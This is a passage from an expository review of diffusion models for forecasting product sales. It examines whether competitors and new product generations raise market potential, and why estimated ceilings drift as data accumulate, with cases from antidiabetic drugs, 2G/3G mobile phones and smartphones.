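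The comparison gives much less evidence about why the ceiling moved. Guseo and Mortarino also tried two other rising curves for the ceiling, a Bass curve without the square root and a curve from the gamma distribution. Each gave a squared correlation of 0.964, nearly the same as the awareness-based ceiling. The data therefore support a ceiling that rises over about a decade, but any smoothly rising curve would fit about as well, so the fit doesn't show whether awareness was the reason.

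The ceiling, K, counts packages, so converting it into patients requires an assumption about how long treatment lasts. A patient who uses one package a month for ten years buys 120, so K would correspond to about 400,000 such patients. If treatment lasted only five years, K would correspond to about 800,000. If doctors began to keep patients on glimepiride for longer, the extra packages would appear in the model as an effect of awareness.

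In an earlier version of the study, *Modeling competition among pharmaceutical drugs* (2014), Guseo and Mortarino fitted the same model to sales up to April 2013 instead of August 2014. The table compares the estimates from the two versions. Its last four rows show how strongly past sales of each drug raise monthly sales of that drug or the other one.

| Estimate | Data to April 2013 | Data to August 2014 |
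|---|---|---|
| Ultimate ceiling, K | 909 million packages | 48.7 million packages |
| Current ceiling in April 2013 | 40 million | 48.5 million |
| Amaryl's effect on Amaryl | 0.0085 | −0.0080 |
| Solosa's effect on Amaryl | −0.0037 | 0.0143 |
| Amaryl's effect on Solosa | 0.0139 | 0.0235 |
| Solosa's effect on Solosa | 0.0261 | 0.0013 |

Adding sixteen months of data reduced the estimated ultimate ceiling by a factor of almost nineteen. The first estimate was clearly a failure of the calculation, since its reported standard error is practically zero. But the earlier fit explained 99.99% of the variance in cumulative sales, so a forecaster who looked only at the fit would not have noticed the failure. The two versions give roughly the same current ceiling for April 2013, which can be estimated from the data much better than the final level.

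The estimates of competition changed as well. With the shorter data, they implied that buyers of Amaryl encouraged others to buy Amaryl, and buyers of Solosa discouraged them. With the longer data, both effects have the opposite sign. Guseo and Mortarino explain the later estimates by saying that Sanofi's promotion gave Amaryl a fast start, and that word of mouth from Amaryl's users then helped Solosa overtake it. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on coefficients whose signs changed when sixteen months of data were added.

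In the later version, Solosa's coefficient of innovation also cannot mean what its name suggests, because it is slightly negative. Taken together, the estimates imply negative cumulative sales for Solosa for almost two years after launch. This error barely affects the fit because it is tiny compared with the 38 million packages estimated for both drugs by August 2014.

The study cannot show whether a rival enlarges a market. Amaryl and Solosa went on sale in the same month, so neither was ever sold without the other, and their shared market potential is an assumption of the model. The study does show that a model of a competitive market can need a changing market potential even when the number of main competitors stays the same.

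### Whether entry causes growth

Entrants seem to raise market potential mostly in markets that were already growing. Firms enter a market because they expect to make money in it, and rising sales are the most visible sign that they will. If entry follows growth, the number of sellers and the market potential will rise together even when entry adds no customers.

Kim and colleagues' three markets include one where firms entered after sales had grown and one where many entered before. Japan's Matsushita licensed its VHS video recorder technology slowly and selectively, and entry followed sales growth. IBM let other companies build compatible personal computers, and many entered ahead of the growth in sales. The estimates agree with these accounts, in that more sales brought more entrants into the video recorder market but not into the other two.

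Estimating entry and sales together is better than treating the number of firms as given, because each can then affect the other. But Kim and colleagues' entry equation contains only sales and the number of existing firms. It has no variable for reasons to enter that are unrelated to demand, so separating the effect of entry on sales from the effect of sales on entry depends on the form of the equations and on which years' figures each one uses.

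Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) studied the introductory period, when sales are still negligible, in new American markets formed over 135 years. Firms that enter at that stage cannot be following a boom, although they may be anticipating one. Competition from new firms made prices fall more, and rapidly falling prices reduced entry. Patent activity was also an important driver of entry, and the presence of large firms was an important driver of price cuts.

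These findings make it likely that entrants enlarge markets partly by lowering prices. But price could also produce a misleading correlation between entry and market potential. If a component becomes cheaper, the product can sell for less, which attracts both buyers and sellers. In that case, market potential would have risen without the new firms. Including price in the model does not resolve this, because it removes any real effect that entrants have through price along with the misleading part of the correlation. The forecaster needs to know why the price fell, and component costs would help show this.

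The clearest evidence would come from entries whose dates were unrelated to demand. For example, a regulator might license a second mobile phone operator in some regions years before others because of administrative delays. If rivals enlarge markets, market potential should rise in each region only after its second operator arrives, while adoption in regions still waiting continues as before. The American mobile phone markets that Krishnan, Bass and Kumar studied might allow such a comparison, if licensing procedures rather than expected sales determined when the second firm started.

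Researchers should also check sales from before a rival's entry before attributing growth to it. If the estimated ceiling was already rising in the two years before the rival arrived, the rival did not start the rise. In Polaroid's case, the figures for 1975 suggest that this check would have raised doubts. Sales in the first few years after entry can help distinguish a higher ceiling from faster adoption, as they can after a price cut.

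Forced exits, like entries, can be used to test whether one brand increases another's sales. Kodak left instant photography in 1986 because it had lost a patent case, not because it thought the market was too small. If Kodak's presence had created most of Polaroid's sales, those sales should have fallen when it left. But the comparison is unreliable because Polaroid introduced a successful new camera, the Spectra, that same year, and the market had been shrinking since 1978.

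A forecaster can use the number of sellers to predict a category's growth without knowing whether it causes that growth, as long as the two remain linked, but a company deciding whether to license its technology to competitors needs to know whether it does. Kim and colleagues suggest that IBM and the workstation maker Sun would benefit from licensed rivals, whose marketing would help spread the technology. This advice is sound only if the rivals attract enough customers who would not otherwise have bought the technology to make up for those they take from the licensor.

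## Successive product generations

A rival brand competes mainly for people who have not bought yet, but a new generation of the product also competes for existing owners by giving them a reason to replace what they have. Third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which brought the internet to phones, drew subscribers from second-generation (2G) networks, which carried calls and text messages. A new generation therefore lowers the market potential of the old one, and it may raise that of the whole category by attracting people who never wanted the old product.

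### The Norton-Bass model

In *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, Norton and Bass combined the Bass model with a model of substitution. For two generations, their equations are

U₁(t) = m₁F₁(t)[1 − F₂(t − τ)]

U₂(t) = F₂(t − τ)[m₂ + m₁F₁(t)]

U₁ and U₂ are the units of the old and new generations in use at time t, and τ is the new generation's launch date. The constant m₁ is the number of people who would eventually use the old generation if nothing replaced it, and the constant m₂ is the number of extra people whom only the new generation attracts. F₁ and F₂ are Bass curves for penetration, each starting at its generation's launch, so F₂ is zero until τ.

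After the launch, F₂ is both the share of the m₂ extra potential adopters who have adopted the new generation and the share of the old generation's users who have moved to it. Norton and Bass gave both generations the same p and q, so a forecaster who knows τ has only four parameters to estimate. If the data are sales instead of units in use, each ceiling is a number of purchases per period, which Langrené and colleagues define as the number of ultimate adopters multiplied by the average rate at which they buy again.

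In the 1987 model, m₁ and m₂ are constant, but the old generation's current ceiling changes. It is m₁[1 − F₂(t − τ)], which equals m₁ until the new generation launches and then falls towards zero. U₁ is this ceiling multiplied by a Bass curve, which is the form of the Guseo-Guidolin solution, z(t) = m(t)w(t). The old generation therefore behaves like a product with a moving ceiling and a growth term. Here the growth term is negative and subtracts the people who leave. A negative term made little sense for cumulative adopters, but it makes sense for units in use because their number can fall.

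Adding the two equations gives the category total:

U₁(t) + U₂(t) = m₁F₁(t) + m₂F₂(t − τ)

The total across the two generations is the sum of two Bass curves with fixed ceilings, like the sum of national curves for a product that launches in several countries. Substitution moves users between generations without changing the total.

Suppose a new generation of the product in the worked example launches in year 10 with the same p and q and attracts 500,000 people who did not want the old one.

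| Year | Current ceiling, old generation | Old generation in use | New generation in use | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 591,000 | 0 | 591,000 |
| 12 | 970,000 | 745,000 | 38,000 | 783,000 |
| 15 | 858,000 | 789,000 | 201,000 | 990,000 |
| 18 | 616,000 | 600,000 | 567,000 | 1,167,000 |
| 25 | 81,000 | 80,000 | 1,378,000 | 1,458,000 |

Use of the old generation peaks at about 802,000 in year 14. In year 18, late adopters still add about 6,000 users, but the growth term subtracts 98,000.

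Of the new generation's 567,000 users in year 18, about 375,000 come from the old generation's market. The equations do not show how many of these people had owned the old product. In *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion*, Jiang and Jain (2012) separate owners who switch from people who skip the old generation. The distinction matters for revenue because owners who switch have paid for both generations.

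The model also assumes that everyone eventually upgrades, that nobody goes back, and that nobody uses both generations at once. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) drops the last two assumptions. In that model, people can switch, use both technologies or return to the old one, depending on what they have learned and how well they retain it. Its curves resemble four patterns of substitution that Adner and Kapoor identified, which range from quick replacement to long survival of the old technology. It can explain why an old generation's ceiling shrinks slowly, but not whether the product category grows, because it has no state for people who use neither technology.

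### 2G and 3G mobile phones in Europe

Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos (2010), in *Innovation diffusion with generation substitution effects*, make the ceiling depend directly on the number of people using the new generation. They treat 2G and 3G as stages of one process, in which N is the total number of mobile subscriptions. Their starting point is the logistic equation, which is the Bass equation without outside influence:

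dN/dt = rN(m − N)

Here r sets the speed of diffusion. The method has five steps:

1. Fit the logistic equation to 2G subscriptions to get r and an initial ceiling, m₀.
2. Fit a separate logistic curve, M(t), to 3G subscriptions from their launch.
3. Let the ceiling rise or fall in proportion to 3G subscriptions, so that m(t) = m₀ + a[M(t) − M₀], where M₀ is the number at launch.
4. Estimate a by regression from the yearly growth of total subscriptions.
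5. Put m(t) into the formula for N(t) and forecast.

If m₀ is 100 subscriptions per 100 people, a is 1.2 and 3G grows from zero to 20 per 100, the ceiling rises to 124 per 100.

The formula in the last step does not solve the intended equation, because Michalakelis and colleagues treat the ceiling as constant in one step of the integration. Differentiating their formula gives the logistic equation plus the growth term, Nm′(t)/m(t). They therefore estimate a without the growth term but forecast with it. In a nearly saturated market, the formula puts total subscriptions close to m₀ + aM(t), the old ceiling plus a times the number of 3G subscriptions.

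The data come from the International Telecommunication Union and cover Austria, Finland, the Netherlands, Italy and Germany. The fixed-ceiling alternative fits separate logistic curves to 2G and 3G and adds them. For the forecasting test, Michalakelis and colleagues withheld the last three observations. Each pair in the table lists the moving-ceiling result first, and mean squared errors are in units of 0.0001.

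| Country | a | Squared error, fit to all data | Squared error, forecasting test | Average percentage error, forecasting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.120 | 17.2 / 19.2 | 17.2 / 17.5 | 16.1 / 16.2 |
| Finland | 0.875 | 3.2 / 4.0 | 2.6 / 7.4 | 2.7 / 3.2 |
| Netherlands | 1.132 | 13.9 / 15.2 | 13.8 / 14.5 | 13.1 / 13.3 |
| Italy | 1.233 | 3.0 / 5.6 | 5.0 / 14.3 | 6.0 / 6.3 |
| Germany | 0.987 | 23.7 / 26.2 | 23.7 / 26.2 | 19.0 / 19.5 |

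The moving ceiling has the smaller error in every country. In the forecasting test it cuts the squared error by about two thirds in Finland and Italy, but by 10% or less in the other three countries. The percentage errors barely differ. Small differences are expected when a is close to one and 2G is nearly saturated, because the moving-ceiling formula is then almost the same as adding the two curves.

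The forecasting test is also weaker than it sounds, because its errors average the three withheld observations with all the earlier ones. Germany's errors are the same in the test as in the fit to all the data. In Finland, the moving ceiling's error is smaller with the last three observations withheld than with them included, which is odd for a measure of forecasting. Michalakelis and colleagues report that a single logistic curve for the whole series was quite inaccurate, but they give no figures. They did not test the Norton-Bass model.

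They interpret a, which is highest in Italy and lowest in Finland, as the intensity of substitution. But their ceiling is for all mobile subscriptions, so if Italians had simply exchanged 2G for 3G, the total would have stayed the same and a would have been near zero. A value near one means that almost every 3G subscription added to the market. Values above one may partly reflect an m₀ that was too low, because the missing subscriptions would then be included in the estimated effect of 3G. With this method, the old generation's ceiling would shrink only if N counted 2G subscriptions alone, and a would then be negative.

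### A longer test in Japan

Shi and Chumnumpan, in *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*, ran a clearer holdout test of the Norton-Bass model. They used monthly subscriptions to Japan's three main mobile operators from January 1996 to November 2010, withheld the last months and tested the 3G forecasts only on those. The average error across the operators was 1.8% over the last five months, 4.6% over the last 15 and 9.9% over the last 30. The 30-month errors were 14.4% for NTT DoCoMo, 0.6% for au and 14.6% for SoftBank.

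Shi and Chumnumpan's own model, which adds influence between brands, was slightly worse over five months (2.4%) but much better over 30 (5.0%). In that model, the operators' combined ceiling for 2G was about 71 million subscriptions and 3G added an estimated 47 million, so a forecaster who kept the 2G ceiling would have missed two fifths of the eventual market.

These are good forecasts, but the forecaster in this test already had more than five years of 3G data from each operator.

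### Forecasting before the next generation exists

Before a new generation launches, the method used for 2G and 3G has no M(t) to fit, so it reduces to a fixed ceiling. The Norton-Bass model has the same limitation because neither m₂ nor τ affects sales before the launch, so they cannot be estimated from earlier data.

In the worked example, a forecaster in year 10 who ignores the new generation predicts that the old one will have 975,000 users in year 18. That is 62% more users than the old generation has that year, but 16% fewer than the whole category has.

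If customers put off buying because they expect something better, sales of the current product slow down. A forecaster could mistake this for saturation and lower the estimate of market potential just before the category expands. Shi, Fernandes and Chumnumpan, in *Diffusion of multi-generational high-technology products*, account for customers who look ahead to future versions, and report that their model fits and forecasts better than earlier ones in the cases they studied.

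One option is to assume a launch date for the next generation. A manufacturer knows its own plans, and an outsider can base the date on licence dates or the gaps between past generations. The table shows how the assumed date changes the forecast for year 15 of the worked example.

| Launch of new generation | Old generation in use, year 15 | Both generations in use, year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 654,000 | 1,064,000 |
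| Year 10 | 789,000 | 990,000 |
| Year 12 | 868,000 | 947,000 |
| Never | 919,000 | 919,000 |

If the new generation launches in year 10 but the forecast assumes year 8, the forecast is 17% too low for the old generation and only 7% too high for the category.

*Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations* (Mahajan and Muller, 1996) concludes from a model of IBM mainframes that a firm should launch a new generation either as soon as it is ready or much later, when the old one is mature. If firms followed this advice, an outsider predicting the launch date would have only two dates to consider. The launch date may also affect how the new generation spreads. Michalakelis and colleagues cite research by Pae and Lehmann, who found that a longer gap between generations goes with slower adoption at first and faster growth later.

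A forecaster cannot infer the size of m₂ from a launch date, so they also have to draw on past generations. Some evidence supports reusing p and q from those generations. Stremersch, Muller and Peres studied 39 generations of 12 products and concluded, as Shi and Chumnumpan report, that newer generations take off sooner but do not have different values of p and q. Islam and Meade, however, rejected constant coefficients in most of their tests on European mobile phones and IBM mainframes, and found that letting the coefficients change would improve forecasts considerably.

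Basing a new generation's ceiling on the previous generation's is riskier. Jha and Saha (2018), in *Diffusion and Forecast of Mobile Service Generations*, forecast 5G subscriptions in four European countries before the service launched. They assumed that 5G would spread as 4G had and that most of its subscribers would come from 3G and 4G. Their 5G ceilings were almost the same as their 4G ceilings in France (33.7 million for 5G and 33.9 million for 4G), Britain and Italy, and about 9% lower in Germany (74.9 million and 82.6 million).

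The 4G ceilings were uncertain. For Germany, the Bass model fitted to 4G subscriptions up to September 2016 gave a ceiling of 33.8 million, well under half the one used in the forecast. Jha and Saha adjusted the ceilings for population growth, but that cannot explain the gap, so the German figure must rest mostly on judgement. The French ceiling stayed at the fitted value, less than half of France's 69 million 2G subscriptions. An error in a ceiling estimated from a few years of 4G data would therefore pass directly into the 5G forecast.

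Li, Armbruster and Kempf (2013), in *A population-growth model for multiple generations of technology products*, built a model of Intel processors for forecasting months or years before a launch. They report that it suits this purpose better than the Bass and Norton-Bass models, so data from past generations can help a manufacturer that launches often and keeps detailed records.

The remaining option is to forecast the category first and split it between generations later. If the new generation only replaces the old one, m₂ is zero and the category total is m₁F₁(t) regardless of the launch date. Jha and Saha's assumption about 5G subscribers is close to this case. If the new generation attracts new people, a category forecast with a fixed ceiling becomes too low, though the error grows slowly. In the worked example, the error is 7% in year 15, five years after the launch, and 32% in year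 25.

Franses and Stremersch (2002), in *Modeling Generational Transitions from Aggregate Data*, also use total category sales to estimate when a new generation took over, without separate figures for each generation. Their model forecast better than a single Bass curve when the sales came from several generations. Once a few years of separate figures exist, a forecaster can divide the total between the old and new generations with an older model by Fisher and Pry, which Michalakelis and colleagues review. In that model, ln[s/(1 − s)] rises linearly over time, where s is the new generation's share. At a slope of 0.5 a year, a share of 50% becomes 62% after one year and 73% after two.

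A company deciding when to close a 2G network cannot plan from the category total, because the date depends on how fast the old generation loses users. It would do better to prepare forecasts for several launch dates and to replace the borrowed values as soon as the new generation has its own sales data.

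## Telling a moving ceiling from an estimation error

A new product generation can raise the ceiling, but the estimate of a fixed ceiling can also rise as sales figures accumulate. A forecaster who sees the estimate rise has to work out which has happened.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, started from three regularities in earlier studies. The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters by the last period observed, as if the market were nearly full whenever the data ended. The estimate of q tends to fall as researchers add later observations, and it tends to be lower when the estimated ceiling is higher.

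Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations by nonlinear least squares, refitting it as they added later observations. On average, when observed penetration rose by 10%, the estimate of the ceiling, m, rose by about 5%, the estimate of q fell by about 10% and the estimate of p rose by about 15%. If the same ratio held over larger changes, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40% when the number of adopters doubled.

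These results could mean that the twelve markets were growing. To test whether growth was needed to explain them, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated diffusion from a Bass model with a fixed ceiling, then fitted the same model to longer and longer stretches of the simulated data. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts as in the twelve markets. In conditions typical of marketing data, a forecaster could underestimate m and p by 20% each and overestimate q by 30%.

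If all three errors occurred together in the worked example, the forecast peak would come after 7.9 years instead of 9, at 107,000 new adopters a year instead of 105,000. A manufacturer could tolerate errors of that size. But the forecast would be 40,000 new adopters instead of 74,000 in year 12, and 10,000 instead of 30,000 in year 15. With sales at two or three times the forecast, most managers would conclude that the market had expanded.

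The journal *Marketing Science* printed an erratum to the article in 1998, which anyone who reuses its exact figures should also consult.

### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate early

Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute this to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information for the number of parameters in the model. Noise, few observations and right censoring, where the data end before diffusion does, make it worse.

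The multiplied-out Bass equation, pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N², helps show why. The first two terms describe a launch followed by exponential growth, and many combinations of p, q and m give them the same values. Only the last term, which slows sales as the market fills, differs between those combinations. In year 2 of the worked example, it subtracts about 360 from a sales rate of 21,000 a year, less than 2%.

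The table compares the worked example with two Bass curves that have quite different ceilings but whose p and q values keep their early sales close to the example's. Each figure is the number of new adopters in that year.

| Year | m = 700,000 (p = 0.0137, q = 0.431) | m = 1,000,000 (p = 0.01, q = 0.4) | m = 2,000,000 (p = 0.0052, q = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,900 | 12,200 | 12,500 |
| 2 | 17,700 | 17,800 | 18,000 |
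| 3 | 25,900 | 25,700 | 25,600 |
| 4 | 36,700 | 36,300 | 36,100 |
| 5 | 49,500 | 49,700 | 50,200 |
| 7 | 74,100 | 81,600 | 91,100 |
| 10 | 69,200 | 103,600 | 168,300 |

For five years, the outer curves stay within 3% of the middle one, a gap that ordinary fluctuations in sales would hide. By year 10, sales under the highest ceiling are 2.4 times those under the lowest. The table also shows that a higher ceiling needs a lower q to match the same early sales, which is why estimates of q and m move in opposite directions.

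*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same difficulty for the logistic curve. With only early- and middle-stage data, the confidence region for the ceiling is extremely wide, even though the data determine the parameters in principle.

Even that depends on knowing the right equation. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that three exact values are enough to fix a logistic curve, but that a forecaster rarely has grounds for assuming the process is logistic. Its counterexample is a quantity that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, L, and only then begins to slow:

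y′ = min(1, 2 − 2y/L) · y

Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until y reaches 0.25, so no statistical method could tell them apart before that point, however precise the data.

*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the Bass model is correct and p is low, a forecaster cannot predict the eventual number of adopters until at least two thirds of the way to the sales peak. Product data from Amazon and epidemic data on COVID-19 supported this. In the worked example, the limit falls in year 6, when 207,000 people have adopted. This is the earliest possible point, so a forecast made in year 7 may still be poor. The limit applies only to forecasts based on the product's own sales.

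*Peak sales time prediction in new product sales* (Krishnan, Feng and Jain, 2023) describes Bass's famous 1966 forecast for colour television, which used three years of sales figures to predict a peak of 6.7 million sets in 1968. Sales peaked that year, at a slightly lower level, after the industry had built capacity for 14 million picture tubes. Counting from the start of 1964, his data covered about two thirds of the time to the peak, so the forecast is consistent with the limit. One accurate forecast from three observations is still weak evidence that others can repeat it. Krishnan and colleagues warn that managers usually have only five to ten early observations, and that noise in so few points seriously affects the predicted peak.

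### Skewed curves and flexible models

Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that estimation error may not be the only cause of a drifting ceiling. Leaving population growth, marketing, economic conditions or differences between buyers out of the model is also likely to make the estimated ceiling rise and q fall. If such an omission caused the drift, adding the missing feature should reduce it. But when they tried more flexible models with extra free parameters on six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

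Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, looked more closely at differences between buyers. Their gamma/shifted Gompertz model lets people differ in how inclined they are to buy, and gives the penetration as

F(t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + βe^(−bt))^α

When α is 1, this is the Bass curve, with b = p + q and β = q/p. Other values of α skew the curve, so sales peak earlier or later than a Bass curve allows. Using simulated data and twelve real series, Bemmaor and Lee found that the direction of the drift depends on the skew. With one kind of skew, the Bass estimates of the ceiling and p rise as data are added, while the estimate of q falls. All three move the other way when the skew is reversed.

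The paper's appendix gives the Bass estimates for each real series as observations accumulate. Each ceiling is a share of the population. Peak times are in years, except for CT scanners, whose peak times are in half-years.

| Innovation | Observations, first and last fit | Estimated ceiling | Estimated q | Peak in last fit | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners | 11, 18 | 29.5%, then 40.9% | 0.622, then 0.367 | 9.8 | 9 |
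| Clothes dryers | 25, 29 | 22.9%, then 27.8% | 0.430, then 0.345 | 22.5 | 21 |
| Ultrasound | 11, 14 | 100%, then 80.1% | 0.504, then 0.621 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Air conditioners | 32, 35 | 28.6%, then 22.5% | 0.274, then 0.370 | 29.8 | 31 |

The estimated ceiling was higher in the last fit than in the first for seven of the twelve series and lower for five. In nine of the twelve, the ceiling rose where sales had peaked earlier than the fitted curve or fell where they had peaked later. This makes sense because a product that peaks early and declines slowly attracts more late buyers than a symmetrical curve predicts.

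The estimated ceiling for CT scanners rose by almost 10% a year for three and a half years, all after sales had peaked. A fixed ceiling and a slow decline in sales would produce the same estimates, which a forecaster could easily have taken for growing demand.

Bemmaor and Lee also question what Van den Bulte and Lilien's test of flexible models can show. They generated data from their own model and fitted both it and the Bass model to those data. The estimates from their own model sometimes drifted much more, even though it was the correct one. Extra parameters make the shortage of information worse even when the feature they describe is real, so a model with a moving ceiling can be correct and still give unstable estimates.

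Over the twelve real series, Bemmaor and Lee report that their model had a lower average absolute error than the Bass model one period ahead (4.65 against 5.05) but a higher one three periods ahead (7.51 against 6.43). CT scanners had by far the largest errors and dominate both averages.

A ceiling that can take any value in any year is the extreme case of a flexible model. Rearranging the Bass equation with m(t) in place of m gives a quadratic in the ceiling:

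pm² + [(q − p)N − n]m − qN² = 0

Here n is the current rate of sales. For any positive p and q and any recorded sales, this equation has exactly one positive solution, so every sales history has a ceiling path that reproduces it exactly. Suppose a forecaster in the worked example, where the ceiling is one million throughout, believes q is 0.5 when it is 0.4. The ceiling that matches the sales is then 563,000 in year 5, 836,000 in year 9 and 983,000 in year 15. The fit is perfect, but the ceiling appears to rise by about three quarters in ten years.

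Practical models restrict how parameters can change over time. *Parameter variation and new product diffusion* (Putsis, 1998) compares models of two consumer durables in which the parameters are fixed, follow a form chosen in advance, or vary randomly over time. Random variation can be stationary, so that a parameter fluctuates around a constant average, or non-stationary, so that it can drift permanently away from its earlier level. Putsis found that the random versions fitted substantially better, sometimes dramatically, and recommends them when a forecaster has little idea how the parameters change.

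The path of a parameter over time can suggest when something in the market changed. But a model that can adjust in every period should fit better anyway, so a better fit does not show that it is tracking the market instead of the noise. A forecaster still has to assume where the parameters will go next.

### R-squared and F-tests

Researchers often support a moving ceiling by reporting a very high R-squared, the share of variance a model explains. For cumulative sales, a high R-squared is almost worthless as evidence because a curve with a badly wrong ceiling can have one nearly as high, as the Bass model did for Hotmail. Guseo and Mortarino make the same point about their own R-squared of 99.996% for the two antidiabetic drugs, and use the measure only to compare models.

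The comparison usually takes the form of an F-test, which measures whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would:

F = R̃²(N − k) / [(1 − R̃²)s]

R̃² is the share of the simpler model's remaining error that the extra parameters remove. N is the number of observations, k is the number of parameters in the larger model, and s is the number of extra parameters. Earlier formulas used N for adopters. The same R̃² gives a larger F when N is larger, on the assumption that each observation is separate evidence.

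Cumulative figures break the assumption that errors are independent. If unusually cold weather cuts sales in March, the total is too low in March and in every month after that. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King and colleagues, 2015) makes the same objection to fitting curves to cumulative case counts, and says the practice leads to overconfidence.

*A comparative experimental and kinetic modeling study of methane production*, which fits S-curves to cumulative gas output, roughly corrects for correlated errors by replacing the number of observations, N, with N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between one period's error and the next. For the drugs, the supplement by Guseo and Mortarino gives a Durbin-Watson statistic of 0.0847, which implies a ρ of about 0.96. With this correction, the 376 monthly totals contain about as much information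 as eight independent observations. The model has eight parameters, so no degrees of freedom are left for a test.

The supplement also repeats the comparison using monthly sales, and F falls from 5,475 to 433. Even if ρ for monthly sales were as high as 0.9, the same correction would leave an F of about 14, well above the usual threshold. So the evidence that a moving ceiling fits these drugs better is sound, though far weaker than it appeared from the original F. The same caution applies to F-tests on cumulative smartphone sales.

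Confidence intervals have similar problems. Boswijk and Franses (2005), in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, showed that the usual t-statistics for p, q and the ceiling m do not follow the t-distribution, so the standard tables give the wrong critical values. In their simulations, the two most common ways of fitting the model seriously overstated the precision of the estimates, and some estimates were substantially biased. They found the same kind of bias in twelve series on compact discs. Even if this year's confidence interval for the ceiling lies entirely above last year's, the ceiling may not have changed, because both intervals may be too narrow.

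More data do not always help because, as Guseo and Mortarino note, diffusion ends, and later observations add no information about how it unfolded.

### Better checks

The simplest improvement is to fit the sales in each period instead of the running total. For the drugs, this raised the estimated ultimate ceiling only from 48.7 to 49.8 million packages, but it tripled the standard error. The larger standard errors are probably closer to the truth because the errors in cumulative data are strongly correlated, although Guseo and Mortarino count the smaller standard errors from those data as an advantage.

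Both models in a comparison should also use the same fitting method. Franses (2003), in *On the Bass diffusion theory, empirical models and out-of-sample forecasting*, held back the last two observations of each of Van den Bulte and Lilien's twelve series and forecast them with several statistical versions of the same Bass model. For a 1948 series on corn, the squared error one period ahead was 3.2 with Bass's original regression and 66.5 with nonlinear least squares. A gap that large could easily be mistaken for an advantage of one theory over another.

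Allowing for correlated errors improved the accuracy of Franses's forecasts one period ahead by a median of 27% for Bass's regression and 11% for nonlinear least squares, but made forecasts two periods ahead less accurate. The correction therefore makes tests more reliable but does little to improve longer forecasts.

Refitting the model on shorter histories shows how far the estimates drift. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that, with a fixed ceiling, the estimated ceiling rose on average about half as fast as the number of adopters, which gives a rough benchmark. A faster rise, or one that continues when sales are close to zero, would more strongly suggest real growth in the ceiling. In a model with a moving ceiling, the forecaster can also check whether the estimate for a past date stays the same as data are added. If the estimate for 2020 changes with each new year of data, the model has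 not measured the ceiling in 2020.

An average over twelve innovations may not suit a particular product, however. A forecaster can build a benchmark for one product by simulation:

1. Fit the fixed-ceiling model to the recorded sales.
2. Use the fitted model to generate a thousand artificial sales histories of the same length, with noise like that in the real data.
3. Fit both the fixed-ceiling and the moving-ceiling model to each history.
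4. Record how much the moving ceiling improves the fit each time.
5. Check how often an improvement as large as the real one appears.

If an improvement in fit as large as the real one appears in 300 of the thousand simulated histories, the real improvement is not evidence of a moving ceiling. This method avoids the F-test's assumption of independent errors, as long as the artificial noise is correlated in the same way as the real noise.

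Guseo and Mortarino's supplement contains a large simulation study of how well their model recovers a moving ceiling when one exists. They generated 1,000 data sets from the model at each of five noise levels, then fitted it to the first 50 periods, by which time the true ceiling had reached about 77% of its final level, K. Because none of the simulated markets had a fixed ceiling, the study cannot show how often the model would find a moving ceiling in a market where the ceiling is fixed.

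The study's estimates of the current ceiling were still much more accurate than its estimates of K. The typical error in the current ceiling over the 50 periods was about 1.3% of K when the noise was 5% of sales, and 2.8% when it was 20%. The typical error in K was 8% at the lower noise level and 68% at the higher one. Guseo and Mortarino warn that a few failed fits can inflate such averages, which probably explains part of the jump. Even so, a forecaster takes a much larger risk by relying on K than by relying on the current ceiling.

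They also generated data from ceilings with other shapes. Two smooth alternatives did little harm. When the ceiling rose in two waves, the typical error in the estimated ceiling was about eight times as large as with the correct shape, yet the fitted sales stayed very close to the true sales for 60 periods. A model can therefore describe sales well, and even forecast them a short way ahead, when its ceiling is wrong.

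This also limits what a holdout test can prove. Suppose the true ceiling is fixed and the fixed-ceiling model underestimates it by 20%. Its forecasts will be too low, and a model with a growing ceiling may beat it because the growth happens to offset the bias. For a firm that only wants to forecast next year's sales, this is a good reason to use the growing ceiling. But a firm that takes the result as proof of a growing market might build more production capacity than it needs.

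Holdout tests are most informative when the withheld period extends well past the sales peak, because forecasts with fixed and growing ceilings differ little before then. If sales settle near zero while the growing-ceiling model still predicts steady purchases, the test is evidence against a growing ceiling, even if that model did better in earlier years. Forecasters seldom have that much sales history for a product they still need to forecast, so they have to run the tests on older products and assume the new one will behave similarly.

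## Global smartphone sales as a test case

In *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets*, Semra Gündüç of Ankara University fitted Bass-type models with four different ceilings to worldwide smartphone sales up to early 2017. More than nine years of later figures, which run well past the peak in first-time purchases, now provide a holdout test of each ceiling.

Gündüç bases the case for a moving ceiling on two changes in how products reach the market. Earlier innovations, such as household goods, often spread within one region under one dominant brand, so a fixed ceiling was reasonable. New products now go on sale around the world, and several similar brands compete from the start. Gündüç expects both changes to enlarge the market, but concedes that there is no data-based evidence for the effect of competing brands. Price, usefulness and social prestige also matter, but modelling each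 would be complicated, so the ceilings in the study depend only on time.

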